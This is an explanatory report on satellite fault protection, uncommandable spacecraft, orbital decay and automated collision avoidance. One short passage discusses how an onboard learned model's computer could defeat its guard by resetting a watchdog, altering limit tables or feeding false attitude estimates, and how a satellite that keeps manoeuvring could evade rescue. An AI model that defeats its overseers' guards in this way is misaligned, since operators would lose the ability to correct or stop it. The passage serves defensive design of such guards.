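LightSail went silent again on 3 June, shortly after it opened its solar panels. Contact returned on 6 June, and Davis (2015) reported that the batteries were charging for the first time since 3 June. The team's working theory was that the power system's fault protection had caused the trouble by overcharging the batteries in sunlight and undercharging them in darkness. The satellite opened its sail on 7 June.

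The team then planned software and hardware watchdogs for the next LightSail. *LightSail Workshop Recaps Lessons Learned from Test Mission* (Davis, 2015) describes how the team also had to decide what the satellite should do after a restart. Frequent restarts had taken up several minutes of many important passes, because operators had to turn the radio on and restore the satellite's previous state. One option was to let the satellite resume sailing after a single restart, but have it switch to minimal power and point for the best radio contact if it restarted again within a set time.

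### When the guarded software is a learned model

A learned model runs on ordinary hardware, so all these protections still apply. Error correction can fix corrupted weights, and a watchdog can restart the model if it hangs. But a model that misreads an image still finishes on time and uses a normal amount of power, so the mistake may not exceed any limit the satellite monitors.

Restarting helps if radiation has corrupted the model's working memory, but it reloads the same weights. If a model turns the panels away from the Sun in response to a certain reflection on the sea, it will do so again after the restart. The rule proposed for LightSail suits this case. After a second failure, the satellite should hand control to a simpler program and lock the model out until operators approve its return. Reverting to an older "known-good" model may not help, since the label means only that the model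 did well in its tests, which may not have included that reflection.

The stored pictures that test a model after an update can also reveal radiation damage. If one picture in every hundred is a test, a damaged classifier that always answers "bird" would give about 100 wrong answers before failing the check, which would take about two seconds on Memon and colleagues' board. The test pictures need different correct answers, because this classifier would pass a test that contained only birds. The repair has to reach the damaged part, which on an FPGA may be the chip's configuration rather than the program. An undamaged model that passes the test could still make mistakes it learned in training.

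A guard also has to be protected from the computer that runs the model, which could defeat it by resetting the watchdog, changing the table of limits or supplying the attitude estimate that the guard checks. A bug could cause any of these, even if the model had no aim of its own. Voting can also fail, because three copies of one model will usually make the same mistake and would then outvote a simple controller that disagreed. The simple controller therefore needs a veto, such as control of a power switch that the model's computer cannot operate. Edge Node Lite came close to this, because a separate microcontroller controlled power to the AI computer.

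Such a guard needs no information about the model. A circuit that cuts the payload's power when the battery falls to 60 per cent works equally well against a hung program, a flipped bit in a model weight and a model that has learned something its makers did not intend. This is a strong argument for simple guards wherever a separate sensor can measure the danger in time for a safe response. Low battery charge and fast rotation can usually be measured and handled this way. On Lewis, however, the gyroscope could not measure the first sign of trouble, and the response to excessive thruster firing was not safe.

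The argument is weaker for thrusters. A battery takes hours to run down, but a short burn changes the orbit at once, so the guard would have to check each burn before the thruster fires.

A network trained to avoid a limit, as InnoCube's was, may stay within that limit and still make other mistakes, so the fact that a guard has never intervened is weak evidence that the network makes good decisions.

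## What happens when a satellite cannot be commanded

If a satellite's onboard protection fails and commands from the ground stop working, the operator can only watch, warn others, and wait until the satellite loses power, falls out of orbit, or another spacecraft can intervene. This has happened to NASA's DART, Intelsat's Galaxy 15 and ESA's Envisat, for different reasons.

### DART had no way to receive commands

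DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was a NASA spacecraft built to find another satellite, MUBLCOM, and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. It reached low Earth orbit on 15 April 2005. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the public summary of a report withheld under export rules, states that DART could neither receive nor carry out commands from the ground. The designers chose this because they thought it suited a demonstration of autonomy. Controllers could only read the spacecraft's telemetry.

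The trouble began in the navigation software, which kept a running estimate of DART's position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and restarted from a GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to more than 100 metres in three minutes. Each new estimate therefore drifted from the measurements until the software reset it, about once every three minutes for the whole mission.

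The team had several chances to prevent this. "There was not one single cause," chief investigator Scott Croomes told reporters, according to SpaceNews. The team knew about the receiver's error but had not installed the fix, and most of its members did not realise that the software used the speed reading. The simulator assumed a perfect receiver. Shortly before launch, the team also changed the gain, which sets how far new measurements can correct the estimate, and schedule pressure kept it from testing the change properly. When investigators used the original gain, the cycle of resets stopped.

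DART kept firing its thrusters to correct errors that were partly in its own calculations, and used far more propellant than planned. Controllers noticed this as it left its waiting orbit to approach MUBLCOM, and realised that the mission would probably end early.

For the last part of the approach, DART was supposed to use a laser sensor that could measure direction and distance. The sensor would start measuring distance only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind MUBLCOM. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. The sensor kept supplying accurate directions but no distances, so DART steered straight at MUBLCOM with a wrong estimate of how far away it was. DART hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres per second, while its software calculated that MUBLCOM was 130 metres away and receding.

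DART also had collision avoidance software, which had started 83 seconds before impact, or about 125 metres away at the final closing speed. But it used the same position and speed estimates as the guidance software, so it could not work out an effective escape. NASA's investigators recommended that future spacecraft of this kind carry a collision sensor completely independent of their main navigation sensors.

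Just under four minutes after the collision, DART calculated that its propellant was almost gone and began its programmed retirement. This calculation was wrong too, as about 30 per cent remained. The retirement went to plan and moved DART away from MUBLCOM, into an orbit that would decay quickly. MUBLCOM restarted after the impact and worked again.

A command receiver would probably have helped. DART flew as planned for its first eight hours and hit MUBLCOM less than three hours later, so controllers would have had at most about two orbits to order it to back away. They learned of the collision only afterwards, but they had seen the heavy propellant use beforehand and could have ordered a retreat without understanding its cause.

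### Galaxy 15 kept transmitting for months

Galaxy 15 is a television satellite in geostationary orbit, far above low Earth orbit. On 5 April 2010 it stopped accepting commands and sending telemetry. Its television equipment kept transmitting while the satellite drifted east past others that used the same frequencies.

Intelsat and the neighbouring operators managed 15 encounters between Galaxy 15 and other satellites. In two of them, Galaxy 15 came within 0.4 degrees of another satellite, about 290 km at that height, according to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*. The satellites were in no danger of colliding, but Galaxy 15's signals could have drowned out its neighbours' broadcasts. Intelsat rerouted signals to avoid this and estimated that the episode would cost it less than $1 million. A navigation service for air traffic in Alaska that used Galaxy 15 stopped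 when the satellite drifted out of position.

Intelsat ruled out solar activity and blamed a discharge of static electricity that disrupted the onboard software. Denig (2010), in a presentation for the US agency NOAA, showed that a large disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field had sent energetic particles past the satellite 48 minutes before the failure. The disturbance makes a build-up of charge plausible, but its timing does not prove that it caused the fault.

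The satellite recovered because its attitude control eventually failed. Clark (2011) reported in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* that the reaction wheels had stored as much momentum as they could hold, and the satellite could no longer keep facing the Earth and the Sun. Its solar panels stopped producing power. Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* gives 23 December as the day the battery ran flat and the command unit reset itself, as designed, while Clark dates the reset to 17 December. By Intelsat's date, the satellite had not responded to its operator's commands for 262 days, and engineers had expected the reset months sooner.

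Intelsat then loaded new software so that Galaxy 15 would still respond to commands after another discharge. The software also turns off the television equipment after 21 days without a command. Intelsat had already sent these changes to its other satellites of the same design in October, while Galaxy 15 was still adrift.

Two lessons carry over to low Earth orbit. A payload can keep running after the satellite stops responding to commands, so it needs a shut-off that does not depend on the command software. A complete loss of power can clear a fault that radio commands cannot fix, and in low Earth orbit that loss could come within hours.

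But a satellite in low Earth orbit might never lose power in this way. Galaxy 15 did, and could then be recovered, because it did not unload its reaction wheels automatically. Many satellites in low Earth orbit do this with electromagnets, so one that stopped responding to commands could keep its panels facing the Sun for years.

### Envisat fell silent

On 8 April 2012, ESA lost contact with Envisat, an environmental satellite of about 8 tonnes orbiting at about 770 km. It had worked for ten years, twice as long as planned, and ESA (2012) reported no signs of deterioration beforehand. For a month, ground stations around the world sent it commands without getting a response.

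With no telemetry, ESA had to rely on outside observations of Envisat. The French imaging satellite Pleiades photographed it from about 100 km away, and a German radar station imaged it from the ground, according to Spaceflight Now. Such images can show whether a satellite has broken apart and which way it is facing, but they reveal little about its electronics.

ESA was left with two explanations. A power regulator might have failed, cutting off both telemetry and telecommands. Or a short circuit might have triggered safe mode, and a second fault might have interrupted the change, leaving the satellite in an unknown state. Either failure could disable most of a satellite's protections, because command-loss timers and hardware-decoded commands need electrical power to work. ESA declared the mission over on 9 May, although the team planned to keep trying to restore contact for two more months.

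Envisat is still in orbit. Observations in 2013 showed it turning about once every 135 seconds.

### Power, tumbling and satellites that revive

A satellite without attitude control usually starts to tumble. Sunlight, air and the Earth's magnetic field exert small turning forces on it, and leaking propellant can exert larger ones. A tumbling satellite can still generate power. A flat solar panel that works on one side collects, averaged over every direction it could face, a quarter of the sunlight it would collect facing the Sun.

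If the imaginary satellite in the previous section, whose AI computer hung, tumbled randomly, its panels would supply about 10 watts in sunlight instead of 40. Its average over an orbit would be 7 watts, enough for the 6 watts it used in safe mode but far short of the 20 watts it normally uses. In safe mode, a satellite like this might keep its receiver running for years.

Batteries also eventually fail. Repeated charging wears them out, and charging a lithium-ion battery below freezing can damage it permanently. Without a working battery, the satellite shuts down each time it enters Earth's shadow. Whether it starts again in sunlight depends on its power system and how the battery failed.

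The amateur radio satellite AMSAT-OSCAR 7 launched in 1974 into an orbit at about 1,450 km and went silent in 1981 when its battery short-circuited. In 2002 a radio amateur heard it transmitting again, most likely because the short circuit had broken open, which let power from the solar panels reach the electronics. It has now worked for more than two decades since then, but only in sunlight, and it restarts after each passage through shadow.

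NASA's IMAGE satellite stopped transmitting in 2005, and an amateur astronomer, Scott Tilley, picked up its signal in January 2018. Its elongated orbit reached far above low Earth orbit. NASA briefly received telemetry before losing the signal again. A silent satellite can start transmitting again, but operators cannot count on it, and the satellite may transmit on frequencies that others now use.

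When operators retire a satellite, they usually try to keep it from switching back on. They empty its tanks, disconnect its battery and switch off its transmitter, which also removes the energy that could cause an explosion. An operator who has lost control of a satellite cannot take these steps. Old satellites can break up decades after their missions end. Whitt (2026) reported in *Another satellite breakup raises concerns about space junk* that the Soviet-era weather satellite Meteor 2-7 broke up in October 2026.

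### How drag brings a satellite down

Thin air reaches well into low Earth orbit and slows every satellite there. The drag force is ½ρv²C_D A, where v is the satellite's speed. Multiplying the force by the length of one circuit, 2πa, gives the energy the satellite loses per orbit. For a nearly circular orbit, this lowers the satellite by approximately

Δa ≈ 2π(C_D A/m)ρa²

where Δa is the altitude lost in one orbit, C_D is the drag coefficient (about 2.2 for a typical satellite), A is the area facing the oncoming air, m is the satellite's mass, ρ is the density of the air and a is the distance from the centre of the Earth.

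The US Standard Atmosphere of 1976, a widely used reference table, gives an air density of 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ kg per cubic metre at 500 km and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ at 800 km, so the air is about 46 times denser at 500 km. A 100 kg satellite with an area of 1 square metre would lose about 3.4 metres of altitude per orbit at 500 km, or 52 metres a day. At 800 km it would lose 8 cm per orbit, or a little over a metre a day.

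As the satellite sinks, the air gets denser and the fall speeds up. The table gives rough estimates of the times for the same 100 kg satellite, calculated by applying the formula step by step all the way down.

| Starting altitude | Loss per orbit at first | Time to re-entry, average Sun | Effect of the Sun's 11-year cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 18 m | 6 months | Perhaps 2 months with an active Sun, over a year with a quiet one |
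| 500 km | 3.4 m | 3 years | Perhaps 1 year with an active Sun, 6 or more if the Sun is becoming quiet |
| 600 km | 0.8 m | 15 years | Shifts the date by several years |
| 800 km | 0.08 m | 200 years | Mostly averages out |

When the Sun is active, it heats the upper atmosphere, which expands and becomes denser at satellite altitudes. At 500 km, the density can vary about tenfold between the quiet and active parts of the solar cycle. By the same method, a satellite like this one would take about 150 years to fall from Envisat's altitude.

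A magnetic storm can have the same effect within hours. In February 2022 SpaceX released 49 Starlink satellites into a low starting orbit during such a storm. *NORAD Tracking of the February 2022 Starlink Satellites* (2023) found that only 11 of them reached a safe orbit. The US military tracked another six in orbits with low points near 200 km, and never listed the remaining 32.

Large, light satellites fall faster than small, dense ones. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026) lists a recent Starlink satellite at 0.064 square metres of area per kilogram and Starcloud-1, a test satellite for orbital data centres, at 0.0045. From 500 km, with average solar activity, the Starlink would come down in about six months and a satellite like Starcloud-1 in about seven years. A denser satellite therefore stays in orbit longer after control is lost, unless its operator has chosen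 a lower orbit.

Drag is a good backstop for a dead satellite, but it is slow to bring down one that can still use its thrusters to hold its altitude. At 500 km, the 100 kg satellite needs a total change in velocity of only about 10 metres per second per year to stay at that height, and electric thrusters on modern satellites can often supply hundreds. If its software stopped accepting commands from the ground but kept maintaining the orbit, the satellite could stay up until it ran out of propellant or its thrusters failed.

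### How often constellation satellites fail

Published failure rates for Starlink differ widely because they measure different things. Lewis reports that 1.3 per cent of all Starlinks launched have failed, compared with 0.3 per cent for OneWeb, a rival internet constellation. He adds that relatively few of the Starlink failures affected a satellite's ability to manoeuvre or leave orbit.

In *Starlink Constellation*, Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) estimated an average failure probability of 0.0128 per cent per day, or about 4.6 per cent a year and 21 per cent over five years. They used public tracking data and re-entry dates, which make it hard to tell whether a satellite broke or SpaceX chose to bring it down early.

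SpaceX brings down many of its Starlink satellites early. In its half-yearly report to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses the satellites' radio use, SpaceX (2026) says it retires satellites based on reliability forecasts and that many of these would never have failed. The report lists 260 re-entries between December 2025 and May 2026. According to Engadget's *Don't lose sleep over reports of 260 Starlink satellites deorbiting* (2026), the company also found a fault in 2024 that was common to a small group of its earliest satellites. Lewis's figure is the better guide to loss of control, though even that is probably too high.

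Counts of dead satellites show the effect of drag in low orbits. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite and Debris Population* (2025) listed 43 dead Starlinks in orbit in July 2025, when 7,943 were active. By late November 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages listed only 14, although the active fleet had grown to 11,177. The number of other dead satellites barely changed, from 3,056 to 3,064, and many of those are too high for drag to remove soon. The low Starlink count therefore reflects fast orbital decay as well as reliability, and it understates how many Starlinks have failed over the years.

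SpaceX's July report lists four satellites that had recently lost the ability to manoeuvre, one in March and three in June. The company attributes all four cases to a "suspected hardware failure". It estimates that one of the satellites, at 462 km, will come down in about 0.81 years. Another re-entered 22 days after it failed.

#### The anomalies of December 2025 and March 2026

Starlink-35956 lost contact with the ground on 17 December 2025 at 418 km. SpaceX announced the next day that the propulsion tank had vented, the orbit had dropped by about 4 km and a small number of trackable objects had come off (Wall, 2025, *A SpaceX Starlink satellite is tumbling and falling out of space*). That drop is equivalent to braking by roughly 2.3 metres per second. The satellite was tumbling but largely intact, and SpaceX had begun sending software to the rest of the fleet to protect it against similar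 events.

LeoLabs, a company that tracks objects with radar, soon raised its estimate of the debris from tens of pieces to hundreds, according to *Starlink's First Space Debris Event*. According to KeepTrack, another satellite, WorldView-3, photographed Starlink-35956 from 241 km away, and the picture supported SpaceX's account that the main structure had survived.

By 2 January the satellite had fallen to 365 km, and it re-entered on 17 January. It lost roughly 200 metres per orbit during the first part of the fall. Using Lewis's figures for the area and mass of a recent Starlink, and the standard air density, the formula gives about 140 metres per orbit. It is therefore a reasonable guide, and a more active Sun than average could explain much of the difference.

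SpaceX has not published a full explanation. LeoLabs concluded that the cause was an "internal energetic source", such as a tank or a battery, not an impact. *Starlink's First Space Debris Event* describes the satellite as still climbing to its working orbit when it failed, but SpaceX's report lists it as removed from operation on 11 December, six days before the failure. The company may already have known of a problem, but the report gives no reason for the removal.

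Starlink-34343 failed on 29 March 2026 at an altitude of about 560 km. LeoLabs detected tens of objects nearby and considered the event similar to the one in December, according to *Second Starlink satellite suffers anomaly, generating debris* (2026). This time SpaceX named a suspected cause, a hardware failure. It said it had removed the "sensitive components", which it did not identify, from future designs and had updated the software on existing satellites.

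Accounts also differ on how long the debris would last. LeoLabs expected the fragments to come down within a few weeks, while EarthSky's *Starlink satellite unexpectedly breaks up, scattering debris* (2026) gives a few years for the large pieces. For solid pieces, the drag formula gives a result closer to EarthSky's estimate. To fall from 560 km in a month at average solar activity, a fragment needs about 1 square metre of area per kilogram, which is plausible for scraps of foil or thin film. A compact piece of metal with a hundredth of that ratio would take about eight years.

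The Starlink fleet had flown for more than 20,000 satellite-years before its first debris event, and the second came after only about 2,600 more. Both satellites involved were less than a year old. This might point to a fault in newer hardware, but even at a rate of one event per 20,000 satellite-years, there was about a 12 per cent chance of another event within 2,600 satellite-years.

SpaceX planned to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 km to 480 km during 2026. The air there is about three times denser, so any that fail will come down much sooner.

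### Sending another spacecraft

A spacecraft can visit a satellite that no longer responds, but few have done so, and most of those went to easy targets. The simplest way to help is to photograph the satellite from a distance, as was done with Envisat and Starlink-35956. Photographs can guide the operator's decisions but cannot change what the satellite does.

| Mission | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
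| MEV-1 and MEV-2 (US), 2020 and 2021 | Two working Intelsat satellites in or near geostationary orbit | Docked with them and took over their steering |
| SJ-21 (China), 2022 | A dead navigation satellite in geostationary orbit | Towed it to a higher disposal orbit |
| ADRAS-J (Japan), 2024 | A 3-tonne rocket stage in low Earth orbit | Inspected it from as close as 15 metres, without docking |
| ClearSpace-1 (ESA), in development | PROBA-1, a satellite of about 95 kg in low Earth orbit | Would grip it and bring it down |

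The MEV spacecraft have docked with satellites that were not designed for docking. They attached to the engine nozzle, which most large geostationary satellites have. Their targets were also under control and held still, but a satellite that has stopped responding may not hold still.

Servicing and removing satellites is still expensive. Intelsat reportedly pays about $13 million a year for the use of one MEV. ESA's 2020 contract for ClearSpace-1 was worth €86 million, and Japan's space agency agreed in 2024 to pay about ¥13 billion for a follow-up to ADRAS-J that would remove the rocket stage. At the ClearSpace-1 price, removing the 3,064 dead satellites that are not Starlinks would cost more than €260 billion. Later missions should be cheaper than the first, but for a satellite at 450 km the operator may do better to wait for drag to bring it down.

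One rescue craft can reach only a limited number of satellites because their orbits differ. In low Earth orbit, changing the tilt of an orbit by 10 degrees requires a velocity change of about 1.3 km per second, which is more than many servicing craft have the fuel for. A craft can sometimes wait for its orbit to drift into line with the target's, but this may take months. Building and launching a new craft takes even longer, so neither option would help with a satellite that posed a danger within days.

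Tumbling makes capture harder because the rescue craft has to match the motion of the part it will grip. On Envisat, a point 10 metres from the axis of rotation would move at about 0.47 metres per second if the satellite still turned once every 135 seconds. That is slower than walking pace, but because the direction keeps changing, the rescue craft would have to thrust continually towards the axis to stay beside that point, using 78 metres per second of velocity change every hour. It could avoid most of this by approaching along the axis, if the axis stays steady and there is something strong to grip at the end of it. Once attached, it would still have to stop the several-tonne satellite from turning without breaking its own arm or the satellite's solar panels.

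The Space Shuttle crew sent to repair NASA's Solar Max satellite in 1984 might not have saved it if it had stopped responding to commands. An astronaut tried to dock with the slowly turning satellite and failed, then made it tumble by grabbing a solar panel. As the satellite's battery ran low, controllers on the ground steadied it by sending commands to its electromagnets. The Shuttle's arm caught it two days after the first attempt.

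A satellite that still manoeuvres could be harder to catch than a tumbling one. Its attitude control might resist attempts to turn it, and its collision avoidance system could move it away from the rescue craft. A speed change of 1 cm per second would carry the satellite about 170 metres away after one orbit, and the rescue craft would have to use propellant to follow. If the satellite relied on the ground for warnings of close approaches, the operator could leave the rescue craft out of them. That would not work if the satellite detected the craft with its own sensors.

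## Automatic collision avoidance and what happens if it stops

A satellite that has stopped responding still crosses the paths of others, so working satellites have to move around it. Operators once planned each of these manoeuvres by hand, but Starlink satellites now make more than 1,100 a day automatically. Low Earth orbit is so crowded that a collision could happen within days or weeks if all manoeuvres stopped.

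### From a radar track to a manoeuvre

Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, describe the process that US operators use to avoid collisions. Its main steps are as follows.

1. Radars on the ground track objects larger than about 10 cm, and the US military's 19th Space Defense Squadron predicts their paths. Operators send the squadron an ephemeris for each working satellite, which is a table of predicted positions that includes planned manoeuvres.
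2. Every eight hours, the squadron compares these paths, typically for the week ahead. It puts an imaginary volume around each object to allow for error. If two volumes meet, the objects have a conjunction.
3. The squadron sends the operator a conjunction data message. This gives the time of closest approach, and the position, velocity and uncertainty of both objects at that moment.
4. The operator calculates the probability of a collision and compares it with a threshold, most often 1 in 10,000. It should also check how good the data are, because a manoeuvre based on a poor track can make the approach more dangerous.
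5. If the risk is too high, the operator chooses a manoeuvre. After a push along the direction of travel, the satellite drifts further from its old position with every orbit, so acting early saves propellant. Waiting gives better data and may show that no manoeuvre is necessary.
6. The operator sends in a new ephemeris before moving, so that the squadron can check the new path and others can learn of it. Newman and Hejduk advise allowing 16 hours for this, in case the plan misses one screening.

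A simple example shows how the threshold works. Suppose a satellite and a dead rocket stage will pass 500 metres apart, and would touch if their centres came within 10 metres of each other. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the line of approach, the probability of collision is approximately

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where R is 10 metres, d is the predicted miss distance of 500 metres and σ is the uncertainty in the distance between the two objects.

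| Uncertainty σ | Probability of collision | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 | Threshold of 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1 in 83,000 | Stay | Move |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | Move | Move |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | Stay | Move |
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | Stay | Stay |

The predicted miss distance is the same in every row, and only the tracking quality changes. The collision probability in the top row is low because the operator hardly knows where the objects will pass, so it does not mean that the satellite is safe. Analysts with different data can therefore disagree widely. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes a close approach between two satellites that could not manoeuvre, for which probability estimates differed tenfold.

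### How a Starlink satellite decides

SpaceX uses the stricter threshold in the table. Its satellites move when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and they also apply limits on miss distance. The company once used 1 in 100,000, according to Astronomy's *SpaceX defends Starlink over collision concerns*.

| Period | Starlink avoidance manoeuvres |
|---|---|
| June to November 2024 | 50,666 |
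| December 2024 to May 2025 | 144,404 |
| June to November 2025 | 148,696 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 207,152 |

The last two periods add up to about 356,000 manoeuvres in a year. In the most recent one, SpaceX reported an annual rate of 36 manoeuvres for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation satellite. These figures count manoeuvres, not near misses. De Selding pointed out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring when the total nearly tripled, so it is hard to tell how much more dangerous the orbits had become.

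*Conjunction Assessment and Deconfliction Paradigm for Co-located Satellite Constellations* (Hejduk, Miller and colleagues, 2023) explains how SpaceX divides collision avoidance work between the ground and its satellites. The paper's contributors included engineers from NASA and SpaceX.

On the ground, the squadron screens an unusually large volume around each satellite's path. The resulting messages describe everything near the path, including objects the satellite would approach only if it manoeuvred. SpaceX uploads these messages to the satellite and turns the satellite's reports of its own position and plans into a predicted path for other operators.

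The onboard software recalculates the satellite's position about every ten minutes and predicts its path 48 hours ahead. If the satellite is going to leave its assigned box in the constellation, the software plans a manoeuvre to keep it there. It then compares the path with the uploaded messages. If any conjunction is too risky, it changes the path and checks again until the path is safe. Routine planning cannot change manoeuvres due within the next 12 hours, but collision avoidance can.

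These steps are calculations and fixed rules, with no learned model, although Hyman calls the system "AI" in *Our increasingly cluttered skies* (2026). SpaceX may have added learned models since 2023. In the system that Hejduk and colleagues describe, errors are most likely to come from wrong data, wrong settings and ordinary bugs.

Orbital data are often missing or wrong. SpaceX complains that many operators share no ephemerides, and that some it receives show satellites hitting the ground when they are actually in stable circular orbits. When SpaceX announced automatic avoidance in 2019, experts told SatNews (2019) that a single source of orbital data was not good enough for automating safety decisions.

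SpaceX has since built a second source of tracking data. *Stargaze* (2026) describes how nearly 30,000 star trackers on the company's satellites also record passing objects, about 30 million times a day. The system can screen for close approaches within minutes. In late 2025, another operator's satellite was due to pass about 9,000 metres from a Starlink satellite. Five hours before the pass, the other operator's satellite manoeuvred without warning, and the predicted distance fell to about 60 metres. Stargaze detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour.

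Someone on duty would have had enough time to check the manoeuvre, since by SpaceX's own account the satellite had a plan with roughly four hours left. SpaceX nevertheless suggests that the manoeuvre might have come too late if it had needed human approval. Fast detection probably mattered more, because the next eight-hourly screening could have come after the encounter. Workload is a better argument for automation. At ten minutes per manoeuvre, reviewing 1,100 a day would fill about 23 eight-hour shifts, and people who approve thousands of mostly harmless alerts tend to stop looking closely.

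Even a system that works perfectly leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, an astronautics professor at the University of Birmingham, says in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026) that a manoeuvre reduces the probability of collision to about one in a million. Starlink may complete its millionth manoeuvre by June 2027. A million manoeuvres at that risk would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision. This result depends heavily on Lewis's round figure, because a remaining risk of one in 10 million would give only about a 10 per cent chance.

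### NASA's Starling tests

NASA launched four Starling CubeSats in July 2023 to test whether a group of satellites could plan and manoeuvre together with little help from the ground. According to NASA's *What is Starling* (2026), the satellites planned and carried out changes to their formation, and shared data over radio links to divide up measurements of the upper atmosphere. They also used their star trackers to spot each other, other satellites and debris.

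When the ground radio on one Starling satellite failed, the team sent it commands and software updates through another. This matters for loss of control because a fleet with such links can reach a satellite that has lost direct contact with the ground, provided the fault is in the radio and not in the computer. The same satellite also had a propulsion fault, and NASA found a bug in how the software handled GPS data. NASA still listed coordinated manoeuvre planning as a gap for satellite swarms.

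NASA then tested Starling with Starlink. The rocket was originally due to release Starling's four CubeSats at 550 km, in the middle of the Starlink fleet. NASA negotiated a higher orbit, but the two groups still came near each other. The plan was to lower the threshold so that harmless approaches would trigger the system, while people watched with kill switches and handled any serious conjunction by hand. A new screening service would return results in less than a minute, and operators would use it to tell each other who would move.

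In March 2025 NASA announced that Starling had accepted responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre itself. NASA later called this a "conjunction simulation test", so the satellites were probably in no real danger. The test showed that the screening service and the onboard planner could work together. However, only Starling had to move, so the test provides little evidence about what happens when both satellites plan to manoeuvre.

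### When both satellites move

Suppose two satellites from different fleets, both of which avoid collisions automatically, are due to pass 50 metres apart. Each calculates that crossing 500 metres higher would be safe if the other keeps to its published path. Both climb 500 metres, so they still pass 50 metres apart.

Hejduk and colleagues conclude that two fleets that manoeuvre automatically cannot rely on the usual screening to avoid each other, because each can plan and carry out a manoeuvre before the other hears of it. Making one fleet responsible for every avoidance manoeuvre is not enough either, since a satellite in the other fleet might make a routine correction at the same moment. Their comparison with the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 is weak, because Cosmos 2251 was dead and could not have moved. In a closer example, China complained to the United Nations in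 2021 that its space station had twice had to avoid Starlink satellites. According to *Astronomy*, the Starlink satellite in one of the two cases appeared to have taken avoiding action too.

Operators already use two kinds of agreement to decide which satellite moves. Under NASA's agreement with SpaceX, Starlink satellites make all the avoidance manoeuvres, while NASA publishes its own planned manoeuvres at least 24 hours ahead and keeps to them. For satellites passing through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often divides responsibility by time. The passing satellite may act early, and the Starlink satellite takes over close to the encounter, so it can still move if the other operator does nothing.

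For Starling, the team designed a shared board that lists each dangerous conjunction. An operator can claim responsibility, refuse it or leave the entry blank. Refusing is useful if its satellite has a broken thruster, because the other operator then knows it has to act.

The team had considered a central authority that would accept only safe paths. Under a first-come, first-served rule, operators who updated their predictions most often would also have been told to move most often, which would have rewarded operators with stale data. Newman and Hejduk add that countries are unlikely to accept one set of rules or one authority.

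A weakness of a voluntary board is that an operator that can decide 12 hours before an encounter can wait for one that has to decide 24 hours before. Hejduk and colleagues would have the licensing authorities check the records afterwards. The board also helps only with operators who use it. By August 2026, the US government's new traffic service, TraCSS, had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, according to *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026). SpaceX says that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither predictions nor contact details.

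### The CRASH Clock

In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) asked how long it would take for two tracked objects to come dangerously close if every satellite stopped manoeuvring. They call the answer the CRASH Clock, short for Collision Realization And Significant Harm.

The calculation treats satellites like the molecules of a gas. In a thin shell around the Earth, the expected number of encounters per second is

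Γ = ½ n² A v V

where n is the number of satellites per cubic kilometre, A is the area within which a pass counts as a possible collision, v is the average relative speed and V is the volume of the shell. For the crowded shell around 550 km, n is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, v is about 10 km per second and V is about 18 billion cubic kilometres. Thiele and colleagues set A at 300 square metres, which means that the centres of two satellites pass within about 10 metres. This gives one possible collision every 11 days in that shell alone. Because n is squared, doubling the number of satellites makes encounters four times as frequent.

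The full clock sums over all shells and all pairs of tracked satellites, rocket stages and debris. For a satellite and a piece of debris, the limit is 5 metres. The calculation assumes that nobody controls the satellites' orientation and that objects are spread at random within each shell. It ignores air drag, new launches and debris too small to track.

| Date of the orbits | Method | CRASH Clock |
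|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | First version | 2.8 days |
| January 2018 | Revised | 164 days |
| June 2025 | Revised | 5.5 days |
| January 2026 | Revised | 3.8 days |
| March 2026 | Revised | 3.0 days |
| May 2026 | Revised | 2.5 days |
| June 2025 | Revised, with passes within 4.8 metres | 23 days |

The first value drew wide attention in December 2025. Aaron Boley, one of the paper's authors, then said in Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* that the value was somewhat too short, and the team revised it after comments from other researchers. The clock has since fallen below that first value because the number of satellites has grown.

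The choice of distance affects the clock most. Two satellites can pass 10 metres apart without touching, and roughly halving the limit makes the clock four times as long. Thiele and colleagues defend the larger distance because a recent Starlink is 29 metres across and may be facing any direction once it is out of control. With either distance, the clock fell thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer who was not involved, told Scientific American for *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions* that the exact number matters less than the trend.

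The formula also assumes random positions, which may not hold because operators arrange constellations so that their satellites miss each other, and that arrangement would take time to break down. The team checked this by simulating the real orbits. Passes within 100 metres happened every 42 minutes in the simulation, compared with every 60 minutes by the formula, so the arrangement did not make them rarer. Passes within 10 metres are too rare to check without many more simulations.

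The clock's 17 per cent chance of a dangerous approach within 24 hours is for all of low Earth orbit together. Some reports misread it, including one in Scientific American that gave it as the chance for the average satellite. The clock covers only the time until the first collision, so it does not predict Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which debris from collisions causes more collisions. That would take decades or longer.

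### One dead satellite and a whole fleet

The clock can be used to compare the loss of one satellite with the loss of a fleet. If no satellites had manoeuvred from their June 2025 orbits, a possible collision involving a Starlink would have happened about every six days. Starlink had some 7,900 active satellites then, so a given satellite would have been involved only about once every 65 to 130 years. A single dead Starlink would normally fall out of orbit long before that, and working satellites could dodge it in the meantime.

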